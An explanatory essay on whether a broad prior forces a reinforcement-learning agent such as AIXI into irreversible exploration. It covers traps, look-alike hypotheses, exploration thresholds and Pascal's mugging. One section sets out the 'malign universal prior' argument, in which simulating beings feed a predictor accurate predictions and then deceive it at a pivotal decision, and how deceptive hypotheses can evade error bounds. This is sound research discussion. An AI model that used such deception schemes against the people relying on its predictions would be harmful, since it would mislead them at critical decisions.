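# Whether a broad prior over possible worlds forces an agent into dangerous experimentation

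## What are a broad prior, a trap and exploration?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such an agent starts without knowing how its environment works. It can exploit what it knows, by repeating the actions that have earned the most reward so far, or explore, by trying something else to see whether that earns more. While exploring, it gives up the reward the familiar actions would have earned. In some worlds it can lose far more, because a single exploratory action does damage that no later action can repair.

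Suppose a room contains a button and a lever. The button has given 0.6 units of reward on each of several thousand presses, and nobody has ever pulled the lever. Pulling it might raise the reward to 1 forever or end all reward forever, and nothing in the room indicates which. An agent certain of either outcome would know whether to pull the lever. An agent with no such certainty, which rules out no world that a computer program could describe, must consider it possible that the most dangerous-looking action is the best one. The question is whether it must therefore pull the lever to find out.

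### The formal setting

At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action given the history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move its motors, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or an automatic check on some goal.

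A hypothesis, or world-model, is a complete rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after any history and any next action. A hypothesis about the room with the lever therefore specifies what follows the first pull, a pull after a million presses, and even sequences of actions that no agent will ever carry out. Much of the textbook theory uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action. The general setting drops that restriction, so a world may change its behaviour at any moment or respond to something the agent did long ago.

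The setting still makes one substantial assumption, that the true world is among the hypotheses. Leike considers this assumption weak when the hypotheses include all computable worlds, because current physical theories are computable and a finite physical system holds a finite amount of information.

Because the agent acts without end, a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. Discounting avoids this by multiplying the reward at step k by a weight γₖ, where the weights have a finite total. The value of a policy in a given world, after a given history, is then the expectation of

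(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …).

The division keeps value between 0, for zero reward forever, and 1, for maximal reward forever. A steady reward of 0.6 has value 0.6 under any discounting. Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon. If each step counts for 99 per cent of the one before, the next 299 steps carry 95 per cent of the total weight, so a disaster lasting 300 steps is nearly as bad for this agent as an eternal one.

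### Broad priors, Bayes-optimality and AIXI

The agent begins with a prior, a set of weights on its hypotheses that express how plausible each one is before any experience. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that its hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then dividing each result by their total. The new weights are the posterior. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on two hypotheses about a button, that it always pays and that it pays half the time. After ten payments in a row, the weights are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first.

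To predict what comes next, the agent averages its hypotheses by their current weights. Write h for the history, a for the next action, e for the observation and reward that follow, and w(ν | h) for the posterior weight of hypothesis ν. The mixture ξ is

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis in the class. Value averages in the same way: the value of a policy in the mixture equals the posterior-weighted average of its values in the separate hypotheses. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy for which this average is highest.

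Such an agent needs no separate instruction to explore. When it plans, it considers what it would learn and how it would use that knowledge, so it may choose an informative action over one with a larger immediate reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, stresses that the agent explores only where it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its world.

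A prior is broad when it gives positive weight to a very large class of hypotheses. The extreme case is a universal prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it as any assignment of positive weights, with a total of at most 1, to all "lower semicomputable" worlds, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This class includes every computable world. The definition leaves the individual weights wide open. The standard choice is

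w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on some fixed universal computer. If one world takes 100 bits to describe and another takes 110, the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer. The longer one still starts above zero, as does every other world in the class. The scheme thus combines Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, with the older principle, which goes back to Epicurus, of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence.

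AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent with this prior. Its inventor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, also describes it in terms of programs in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). The agent considers every program that reproduces the observations and rewards received so far, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and chooses the action with the highest weighted future reward. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is a theoretical ideal. It is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average over all the worlds, weighted by the prior, but another agent may do much better in any single world.

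### Traps, and why theory usually excludes them

A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the reward an agent can obtain and from which it cannot return. Researchers usually exclude traps by assuming that the world is ergodic, which means that every state can be reached from every other, so every mistake is reversible. Leike's definition requires that the agent get from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps whatever policy it follows, while Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, require only that some policy lead from any state to any other.

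The assumption is common because the standard guarantees fail without it. These guarantees limit regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy that started from the same point. Theorists call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. Leike cites a typical bound for ergodic MDPs, which grows (up to logarithmic factors) as d·S·√(A·t) after t steps with S states and A actions. The factor d is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

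There are other ways to make errors recoverable. In episodic problems, the world returns to a starting state every so many steps, which confines the damage from any mistake to one episode. Another way is to change what counts as success, by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has ruined itself passes this test, since all its actions are now equally worthless. Asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's value to approach the best still attainable in every world of the class, measures success in this way.

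Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming the world is ergodic is more dangerous than other simplifying assumptions, which often do little harm in practice. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise usually does only slightly worse when the real noise has another shape, but one designed for ergodic worlds may fail catastrophically in the real world because its designers assumed that catastrophes couldn't happen.

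### The Heaven or Hell problem

The standard example of how traps affect learning has two actions and two possible worlds. In one world, taking action A at the first step leads to heaven, the literature's name for maximal reward forever, and taking action B leads to hell, zero reward forever. In the other world, A leads to hell and B leads to heaven. The agent's later actions make no difference. Leike traces the example to section 5.3.2 of Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, but Hutter had already used it in the 2003 article under the name "HeavenHell".

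An agent that knew which world it was in would collect a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't know, then whichever action it picks, there is a world in which it gets no reward. Randomising does not solve this. If the agent takes A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)·T in the world where A is good and p·T in the world where A is bad. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Osband and Van Roy (2016) make the same point about averages in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*. If the two worlds are equally likely, no algorithm has expected regret below T/2, even one that knows everything about the problem except which action is which.

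In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of a very large number N gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. An unlucky agent can waste N − 1 steps before it finds the right action, but its loss is finite because it collects full reward from then on. Heaven or Hell has only two actions, yet an agent that chooses wrongly keeps losing reward forever. The obstacle is that the agent's only trial is also its final decision, not that it has too many actions to search.

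Plaut and colleagues argue that learning agents in general face this problem. An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it. They conclude that no agent can be sure of high reward without further assumptions, and they group the assumptions theorists have used into three kinds. The first is that errors are recoverable, as above. The second is that the agent has prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or one policy that is certainly safe. The third is that the agent has outside help from a mentor, who can choose an action when asked.

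Heaven or Hell differs from the room with the lever only in that its agent has to gamble. In the room, the agent can keep pressing the button instead, but it still cannot guarantee low regret. Never pulling the lever loses 0.4 per step if the lever is good, and pulling it at once loses 0.6 per step if it is bad. Pressing the button does not reveal whether the lever is good, so delaying the pull reduces the loss in one case only by increasing it in the other. However the agent times or randomises its pull, its expected regret over T steps is at least 0.24·T in one of the two cases.

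According to this result, no policy is guaranteed to avoid large regret. The agent can still either pull or abstain, and the result doesn't determine which it will do. An argument that the agent is forced to pull therefore needs a further premise.

### Breadth, weights and the decision rule

Three features of an agent could supply that premise, and discussions of dangerous exploration often run them together.

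A broad hypothesis class makes the dilemma general, though two hypotheses are enough to create it, as in Heaven or Hell. A designer who writes down a short list of hypotheses may leave out the one in which the lever is ruinous, or the one in which it is wonderful. A class containing all computable worlds includes both, for this lever and for every other untried action.

Whether a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the lever also depends on the weights in its prior. Two such agents can have the same two hypotheses about the lever, rule out neither, and still act differently. An agent that gives the happy hypothesis a weight of 0.01 leaves the lever alone, because pulling has an expected value of 0.01 against 0.6 for the button, while an agent that gives it 0.99 pulls. The weights can vary just as freely among universal priors, which all cover the same enormous class. Leike and Hutter proved that for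 any computable policy, however foolish, some universal prior makes the Bayes-optimal agent perform almost exactly as that policy would.

The remaining candidate is the decision rule, which turns beliefs into actions. With the class fixed and the happy hypothesis weighted at 0.3, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the button, since 0.3 is less than 0.6. An agent that acts on the most favourable hypothesis it still finds plausible pulls the lever. One that plans for the worst plausible case would not pull it even at much better odds. Cohen and colleagues prove that sufficiently thorough explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated. They describe the theorem as applying to agents that cannot exclude any computable world in advance, but it also requires the agent to be asymptotically optimal, which is a condition on how the agent acts. AIXI excludes no computable world, but it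 is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not cover it.

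## Why can past experience not settle what an untried action will do?

An agent that has pressed the button 3,000 times has learned a great deal about the button and something about the untried lever, because hypotheses that describe the room badly have lost weight along the way. But in a class that contains every computable world, however many times the agent presses the button, for each hypothesis that fits the record there are others that fit it equally well and predict a different result from pulling the lever.

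### Building a look-alike

Suppose an event E, such as the first pull of the lever, has never happened in the true world, μ. A look-alike hypothesis agrees with μ until E happens and differs from it afterwards. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build a grim version as a step in a proof about cautious agents. The program for this version, μ_hell, runs μ and checks at every step whether E has happened. It passes on μ's observations and rewards unchanged until E happens, then outputs a reward of 0 forever. Replacing the 0 with 1 gives another look-alike, μ_heaven.

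Bayes' rule compares a copy with the original as follows, where h is the history so far:

w(μ_hell | h) / w(μ | h) = [w(μ_hell) / w(μ)] × [μ_hell(h) / μ(h)].

The last fraction is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assigned to the history. As long as E has not happened, those probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1, so the ratio of the weights stays at its prior value. The same holds for μ_heaven.

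Suppose that each press of the button also lights a lamp, which shows red or green with equal probability. The true model and both copies each give any particular record of 3,000 colours a probability of 2^(−3000), so Bayes' rule multiplies all three weights by the same number and their ratios don't change. If half the lights were green, the weight of an ordinary rival that put the probability of green at 60 per cent would fall by a factor of more than 10^26 relative to the true model's.

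Cohen and Hutter show that the true model is unlikely to lose almost all of its weight. This matters because the copies' weights stay in a fixed ratio to the true model's, so they would shrink with it. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, so there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it never falls to a hundredth of that value. On average, the true model's weight rises as evidence eliminates its rivals, and the copies' weights rise too.

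A smaller hypothesis class may still contain the copies. Cohen and Hutter consider classes that contain only the worlds a program can simulate within some limit on time and memory. If checking for E takes little enough time and memory, the copy meets the same kind of limit as the original, so it also belongs to the class. For example, a class restricted to worlds computable in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps, still contains a copy for every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

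### How much weight the copies have

If describing E and the switch adds 20 bits to the shortest program for μ, the standard weighting gives each copy 2^(−20) of the true model's weight, or about one millionth. For an event that takes 40 bits to describe, the share is about a trillionth. "A pull after exactly 4,817 presses" takes longer to describe than "the first pull of the lever", so its copies start with less weight.

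Past experience is therefore useful. The true model makes its own prediction about the lever, and it outweighs each copy by a million to one. If the agent has seen dozens of levers in other rooms, that evidence favours models with the right general law about levers, which also applies to this one. But more of the same experience cannot widen the gap between the true model and its copies, so the odds remain a million to one whether the agent has pressed the button for an hour or a century.

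Understanding the world does not always provide clues about its traps. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, gives an example from physics. Suppose that the only way to escape the eventual heat death of the universe is to trigger a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and that physicists do not know which of string theory's possible vacuums they live in. They could find out only by running high-energy experiments that might set off an uncontrolled collapse.

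Simplicity does little to separate the good copy from the bad one. The programs for μ_heaven and μ_hell are the same except for the number they output after E. One number may take a bit or two more to write than the other, depending on the universal computer used to measure program length, but that changes the odds only by a factor of two to four. Whether an agent should act on such small, nearly balanced weights depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

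A Bayes-optimal agent's best action also does not depend on whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. Kosoy imagines an action A that leads to heaven with 70 per cent probability and otherwise to hell, and an action B that leads to either with equal probability. The problem is easy if we treat it as a single world in which chance decides the outcome, because A is better and there is nothing to learn. If we treat it as a set of possible deterministic worlds, it contains a trap, since A leads to hell in some of them. Each action has the same overall probabilities of heaven and hell in both cases, so the agent should choose A in both.

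A look-alike can copy the predictions of a whole universal mixture instead of the true world. Leike and Hutter use such a hypothesis to prove that a universal prior can make an agent follow almost any policy. The hypothesis matches the mixture until the agent first departs from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. Its weight stays exactly constant while the agent follows the policy, so if the prior gives it a large weight, it still has that weight after a million steps.

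### Accurate prediction along the path taken

This may seem to conflict with the best-known result about universal priors. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced these priors in the 1960s, used one for pure prediction, a method now called Solomonoff induction. When it predicts an infinite computable sequence of bits, the total number of mistakes is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If that program is 100 bits long, the method makes fewer than 140 mistakes in total.

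The bound holds because the predictor keeps testing every hypothesis about the sequence it observes. For each n, there is a look-alike hypothesis on which the button gives its usual reward for n presses and nothing afterwards. A reward on press n + 1 refutes that hypothesis, so each rewarded press eliminates one look-alike, and the combined weight of those that remain tends to zero. This weight falls more slowly than any computable rate because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. For example, a hypothesis on which the button fails after 10^100 presses survives for a very long time.

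Nothing comparable happens to hypotheses about the lever. For an agent that acts, the corresponding theorem covers the value of the policy it actually follows. If the agent follows a policy π in the true world μ, then with probability 1

V(π in ξ) − V(π in μ) → 0,

where V is the value from the current history onward and ξ is the agent's mixture. As Leike and Hutter put it, AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not that of "counterfactual actions that it does not take".

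In the room with the lever, the agent's estimate for pressing the button forever converges to the correct value, 0.6. Its estimate for pulling the lever can stay at 0.01 or 0.99 forever, whatever the lever would really do. Even an estimate that is wrong by almost the full range never produces a prediction error, because the agent observes nothing that could contradict it.

### The malign-prior argument

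The switch makes the programs for the copies μ_heaven and μ_hell longer, because they must specify E and its consequences. In the example above, the extra length lowers each copy's prior weight by a factor of a million. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior also contains hypotheses that predict well for a long time and then make misleading predictions at a critical decision, without losing prior weight for the change. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument and the main replies.

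The argument concerns people who use a universal prior to make an important prediction. In an example from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, people give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask for the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought. The prediction gives them an answer a year early, so if it is false, they may act on it long before the real answer arrives.

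A universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. Xu considers several programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the Earth, and another the whole universe from the beginning of time. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. The laws and starting state of a universe may be shorter to write down than the state of one planet, so a program that simulates a whole universe could be among the shortest.

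If that other universe produces intelligent beings, they may work out that their physics is simple and that their behaviour therefore influences other people's universal priors. They could then use an easily located part of their world to transmit accurate predictions about ours. The hypothesis that contains them would gain weight as the predictions came true. When somebody here was about to make a decision that the beings cared about, the beings could transmit a false prediction.

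Xu estimates that specifying such a universe takes little information. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells on which simple patterns can grow and copy themselves, fit into 6 bytes in one compact programming language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 bytes, and an instruction to read out one cell at regular intervals 2 more. Allowing for error, Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Singling out one important decision in our world would take at least a million bytes.

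An honest hypothesis has to contain that information in some form, because it must locate the right sensor in the right place. The simulators need to specify less of it because they search for places where someone is using a universal prior to decide something important. Xu guesses that they would care about one universe in a million to a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those cases would raise their weight there by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits, which is more than the 20 bits the plain look-alike lost to its switch.

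These figures are guesses about which programs are short, whereas the look-alike construction rests on a proof. If the guesses are roughly right, misleading hypotheses could have far more than a millionth of the true model's weight. Kosoy connects this with traps. At every such "pivot point", the agent faces a decision with irreversible consequences, and its earlier evidence cannot help because the misleading hypothesis has predicted all of it correctly.

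### Objections and replies

μ_hell predicts honestly and then switches, so it must be longer than a program that only predicts honestly. Xu argues that a simulated universe doesn't need the switch written into it, because its inhabitants choose to deceive. The program contains only physical laws, a starting state and a rule for reading out the result, and it would be just as long if the inhabitants stayed honest.

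The strategy might be difficult to carry out, however, because the inhabitants cannot see which part of their world the program reads out, and the simplest places to read from may have produced most of their output before life evolved. Xu reports Christiano's reply that a program that simulates our universe has a similar problem, since it must also find one particular sensor in it. The readout from the inhabitants' world only has to be simple compared with the readouts of other programs that predict equally well.

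Simulators with conflicting aims might also cancel one another out. Xu answers that a universe's prior weight falls so steeply with the length of its description that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even 100 evenly matched universes could share the influence if each intervened with a probability of 1 per cent. The computing time needed for simulation is a further obstacle, because it matters to the simulators even though it does not affect the prior. Xu treats that as an empirical question.

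In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that beings in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, because no computer can calculate it. At most they can simulate people who use a practical approximation. Such people would favour programs that finish quickly, which counts against a program that must first run an entire universe. A commenter objected that influencing a process takes less than reproducing it, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will weigh the advice without building a second government. In reply, nostalgebraist said that a small idealisation can change the outcome completely, as when a model of air flow leaves out the thin layer of air around a wing.

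Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously for a different reason. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is part of the world. Its data could come from anywhere, even the inside of a star, so an honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a reasoner. A hypothesis in which the data come from simulators who care only about decision-makers can omit most of that description. The dispute then depends on whether describing the physics of the simulators' universe takes more bits than the honest hypothesis needs to locate the sensor, and Wyeth finds the answer unclear.

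Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice, because the simulators' universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care strongly about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that they will interfere also loses weight each time a likely moment for interference passes without incident. Likely moments have short descriptions, and they become rare over time because fewer than 2^n descriptions are shorter than n bits. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, thinks the simulators could avoid this loss of weight by ending each simulation after they interfere and starting another from a point where nobody has interfered. Wyeth expects the agent to learn eventually that nobody is interfering, but concedes that fear of interference could affect it for many years.

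Two other contributors doubt that the universal prior is the source of the problem. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, replaces it with an honest, superintelligent oracle. People ask the oracle whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with aliens or of having given in to them. War comes out better by any normal calculation, but the oracle then considers that it may be in a simulation, which makes its answer vulnerable to manipulation. Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, expects the problem in any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions. A narrower or faster prior would not be enough to remove it.

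In the comments on Wyeth's post, one commenter argued that the bounds on prediction errors survive even in a computable version of Solomonoff induction, with limits on program length and running time, and that they rule out serious deception. Another replied that a deceptive hypothesis can stay well within these bounds. If the best honest program has 100 bits, the bound allows a total loss of about 100 bits, while a single false prediction made with 99.9 per cent confidence adds only about 10. A deceptive hypothesis can also limit its false predictions to actions the agent is unlikely to take, and these add no loss if the agent never takes those actions. For example, if it falsely predicts that pulling the lever leads to ruin, and the agent therefore never pulls it, no observation will contradict the prediction.

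## When does an agent that maximises expected reward test a suspected trap?

An agent that maximises expected reward compares the value of the familiar action with the expected value of the untried one. The comparison depends on the weights of the look-alike hypotheses, which stay the same however long the agent watches, and on how much reward the familiar action yields, how long a failure lasts and how heavily the agent discounts the future.

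### The threshold for a test

Suppose the safe action gives reward s at every step, so its value is s. With probability p, the untried action leads to heaven, which has value 1; otherwise it fails. A single trial reveals which. Each step counts for γ times as much as the one before.

If failure is permanent, it has value 0. Trying the action is then worth p, and the agent tries it only when

p > s.

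If failure costs a single step, the agent receives nothing once and then returns to the safe action, which gives this outcome a value of γs. Trying the action is worth p + (1 − p)γs, and this exceeds s when

p > s(1 − γ) / (1 − γs).

The numerator is the loss from a failed test, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and failure. With s = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.005/0.505, or about 1 per cent, if failure loses one step of reward, and 50 per cent if failure is permanent. An agent that gives heaven a 10 per cent chance therefore tries the action in the first case but not the second.

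### How extra hypotheses change the decision

An agent is rarely sure how long a failure would last. Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about a lever, in a room where the button gives a reward of 0.5. It assigns 2 per cent to heaven and 98 per cent to losing one step of reward. Pulling the lever is worth 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.495 = 0.505, which is more than 0.5, so the agent pulls it.

Suppose 10 percentage points of weight move from the hypothesis of a one-step loss to a new hypothesis on which the lever leads to hell. Pulling the lever is then worth 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.495 = 0.456, so the agent stays with the button. Moving a little over 1 point would have been enough, because pulling was originally worth only 0.005 more than the button.

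The agent with fewer hypotheses is the reckless one here because none of its hypotheses includes irreversible harm. It calculates expected reward correctly but treats every failure as a small loss. Designers leave out the same possibility when they assume an ergodic world, where an agent can recover from any mistake.

Breadth has the opposite effect when the narrow class leaves out heaven. An agent certain that the lever wastes one step values a pull at 0.495 and never pulls. If it moves 2 percentage points of weight to heaven, the value rises to 0.505 and it pulls. An agent certain that the lever leads to hell would have to move more than half its weight to heaven before it pulled.

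A class of all computable worlds adds both heaven and hell hypotheses. If the two receive equal weight, their average value is 0.5. When the safe action yields more than 0.5, adding them cannot justify a test, because testing has a lower expected value than the safe action, both across the pair and in worlds where it only loses one step of reward. When it yields less, they favour a test, but they may have too little weight to make testing the better choice.

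### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayes-optimal agent explores at first and later stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives either 0 forever, or 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onward. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i in the second, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. Its discount factor is 0.9.

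If the agent tries action 1 at step 0 and returns to action 0 for good after a failure, its expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

Never trying action 1 is worth 0.5, while trying it once at step 2 is worth about 0.627, because by then the action yields reward in worlds that hold 3/8 of the prior weight. The best policy must therefore explore at some point, though not necessarily immediately.

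Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This refutes every hypothesis on which the action starts to pay at step 100 or earlier. The later starting steps now have a combined weight of 1/103, and "never" has 102/103. Even if every later starting step gave the agent full value, another try would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. Nothing the agent sees while taking action 0 can change these weights, so it never tries action 1 again.

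With s = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the threshold formula requires a success probability above 1/11 for a test to be worthwhile. After a failure at step m, the probability that action 1 will ever succeed is 1/(m + 3), so one failure at step 9 or later ends exploration permanently.

Nothing in this example does lasting damage. The agent stops trying action 1 because it expects further tries to lose more reward than they gain. If action 1 starts to yield reward at step 150, the agent collects 0.5 forever when it could have had 1. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless consider stopping reasonable, given what happens to agents that explore thoroughly.

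Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI settles the trade-off between exploring and exploiting "implicitly", without a bonus for novelty. That does not make the outcome safe, since the agent with two hypotheses about the lever also settled the trade-off implicitly, and it pulled the lever. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which proposes a pessimistic variant of AIXI, notes that AIXI may stop exploring too early and that its prior determines whether it avoids traps or enters them.

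### Patience

The choice of γ is also up to the designer. Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks without an end have no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones. If a failure lasts n steps, γⁿ replaces γ in the threshold formula. For a safe action that pays 0.5, the agent needs the following probability of heaven before it runs the test:

| Length of failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
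|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 steps | 39% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 39% | 8.7% |
| Permanent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A more patient agent accepts longer failures for the same chance of heaven, because a fixed number of lost steps is a smaller share of its future. Patience does not lower the chance of heaven it requires before risking a permanent failure, because that failure lasts for its whole future, however it weighs that future.

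When the agent takes all three outcomes seriously, with weight p on heaven, q on hell and the rest on a one-step loss, it runs the test when

p(1 − γs) > s(1 − γ) + qγs.

As γ approaches 1, the effect of the lost step disappears and the condition becomes p/q > s/(1 − s). An extremely patient agent therefore decides by the ratio of the probability of heaven to that of hell, even if both probabilities are very small.

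Suppose an agent is almost certain that the lever wastes one step, but assigns a weight of one in a million to each of two look-alike hypotheses, which copy its model except that the lever leads to heaven in one and hell in the other. If the button gives a reward of 0.6, the agent never pulls the lever, however patient it is. If the button gives 0.4, the agent pulls the lever once its average horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds about 2 million steps.

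A difference of one bit in program length can change the agent's decision. If the heaven program is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight of the other copy. That ratio of 2 exceeds 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a sufficiently patient agent gives up even the better button.

Without discounting, there may be no best time to act. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to more general utility functions, which assign a number to a whole history. An optimal policy is guaranteed only if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Under one discontinuous function, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that keeps waiting never takes it.

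### Unbounded rewards and Pascal's mugging

The rewards considered so far lie between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can add at most a millionth to the value of an action. If rewards have no upper limit, even a hypothesis with a tiny weight can add a lot to an action's value, provided the reward it predicts is large enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. Even the far smaller 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

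A short program can compute a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis on which that many lives are at stake need not be much longer than one on which ten are. As hypotheses get longer, the payoff can therefore grow far faster than the prior weight shrinks, and a tiny difference between improbable hypotheses can outweigh everything else.

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with an offer and used smaller numbers. His Pascal values happy days without limit, is not averse to risk and doesn't discount the future. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

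A lever could pose the same problem as Pascal's mugging. If an agent's possible rewards are unbounded and its loss from ruin is limited, it will pull the lever even when ruin is almost certain, as long as the reward for pulling it is large enough under some hypothesis. If the possible losses are unbounded too, an equally improbable hypothesis under which pulling the lever causes a large enough loss can lead the agent not to pull it.

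Expected reward can be undefined for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that feeds inputs to an unknown function and values the outputs. The agent has tested a finite number of inputs and gives positive weight to every computable function that fits the results. The weights may shrink as programs get longer, but no faster than some computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untested input is undefined.

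The proof resembles the construction of look-alikes. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs outputs when given the untested input. B(x) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, because otherwise a program could compute that function at its own position in the list and output a larger number. For each record output, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that repeats the known results on tested inputs and gives the untested one a utility at least that large in absolute value. Infinitely often, this absolute value is larger than 1 divided by the hypothesis's weight, so the hypothesis adds a term of size 1 or more to the expected utility and the sum does not converge.

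In that setting, an input the agent has already tested still has a known value, as the button would. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on what it perceives. There the problem affects every policy, even one that only presses the button, because under some hypotheses that fit the record, the agent receives enormous utility whatever it does. If utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy has an undefined expected utility, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between pulling the lever and leaving it alone.

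### Replies to the mugging

One reply is that improbable promises and threats cancel out, since paying the mugger may be as likely to kill those people as refusing. People often answer Pascal's wager the same way. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness justifies belief in God, but for every such god we can imagine another who rewards disbelief. Yudkowsky replies that finite quantities would have to cancel exactly, and any remainder would still be enormous. A commenter on his post adds that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the mugger's statement makes refusing more likely to kill those people than paying. Cancellation doesn't avoid de Blanc's result either, because a series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more has no finite sum.

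Other replies change the prior. An agent could penalise hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute, which would make 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people very improbable. Yudkowsky objects that the same penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since that takes less computation.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a comment cited by the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*, suggested penalising the claim that one person can affect so many others, because the more people a decision supposedly affects, the less likely it is that any given person is the one who makes it. Yudkowsky objects that under this "leverage penalty" no amount of evidence could convince the agent, even if the mugger performed miracles in front of it. The penalty also does little to discount a lever that promises a vast reward to the agent alone.

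In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities. The two then discuss how far this would help him plan for future muggings.

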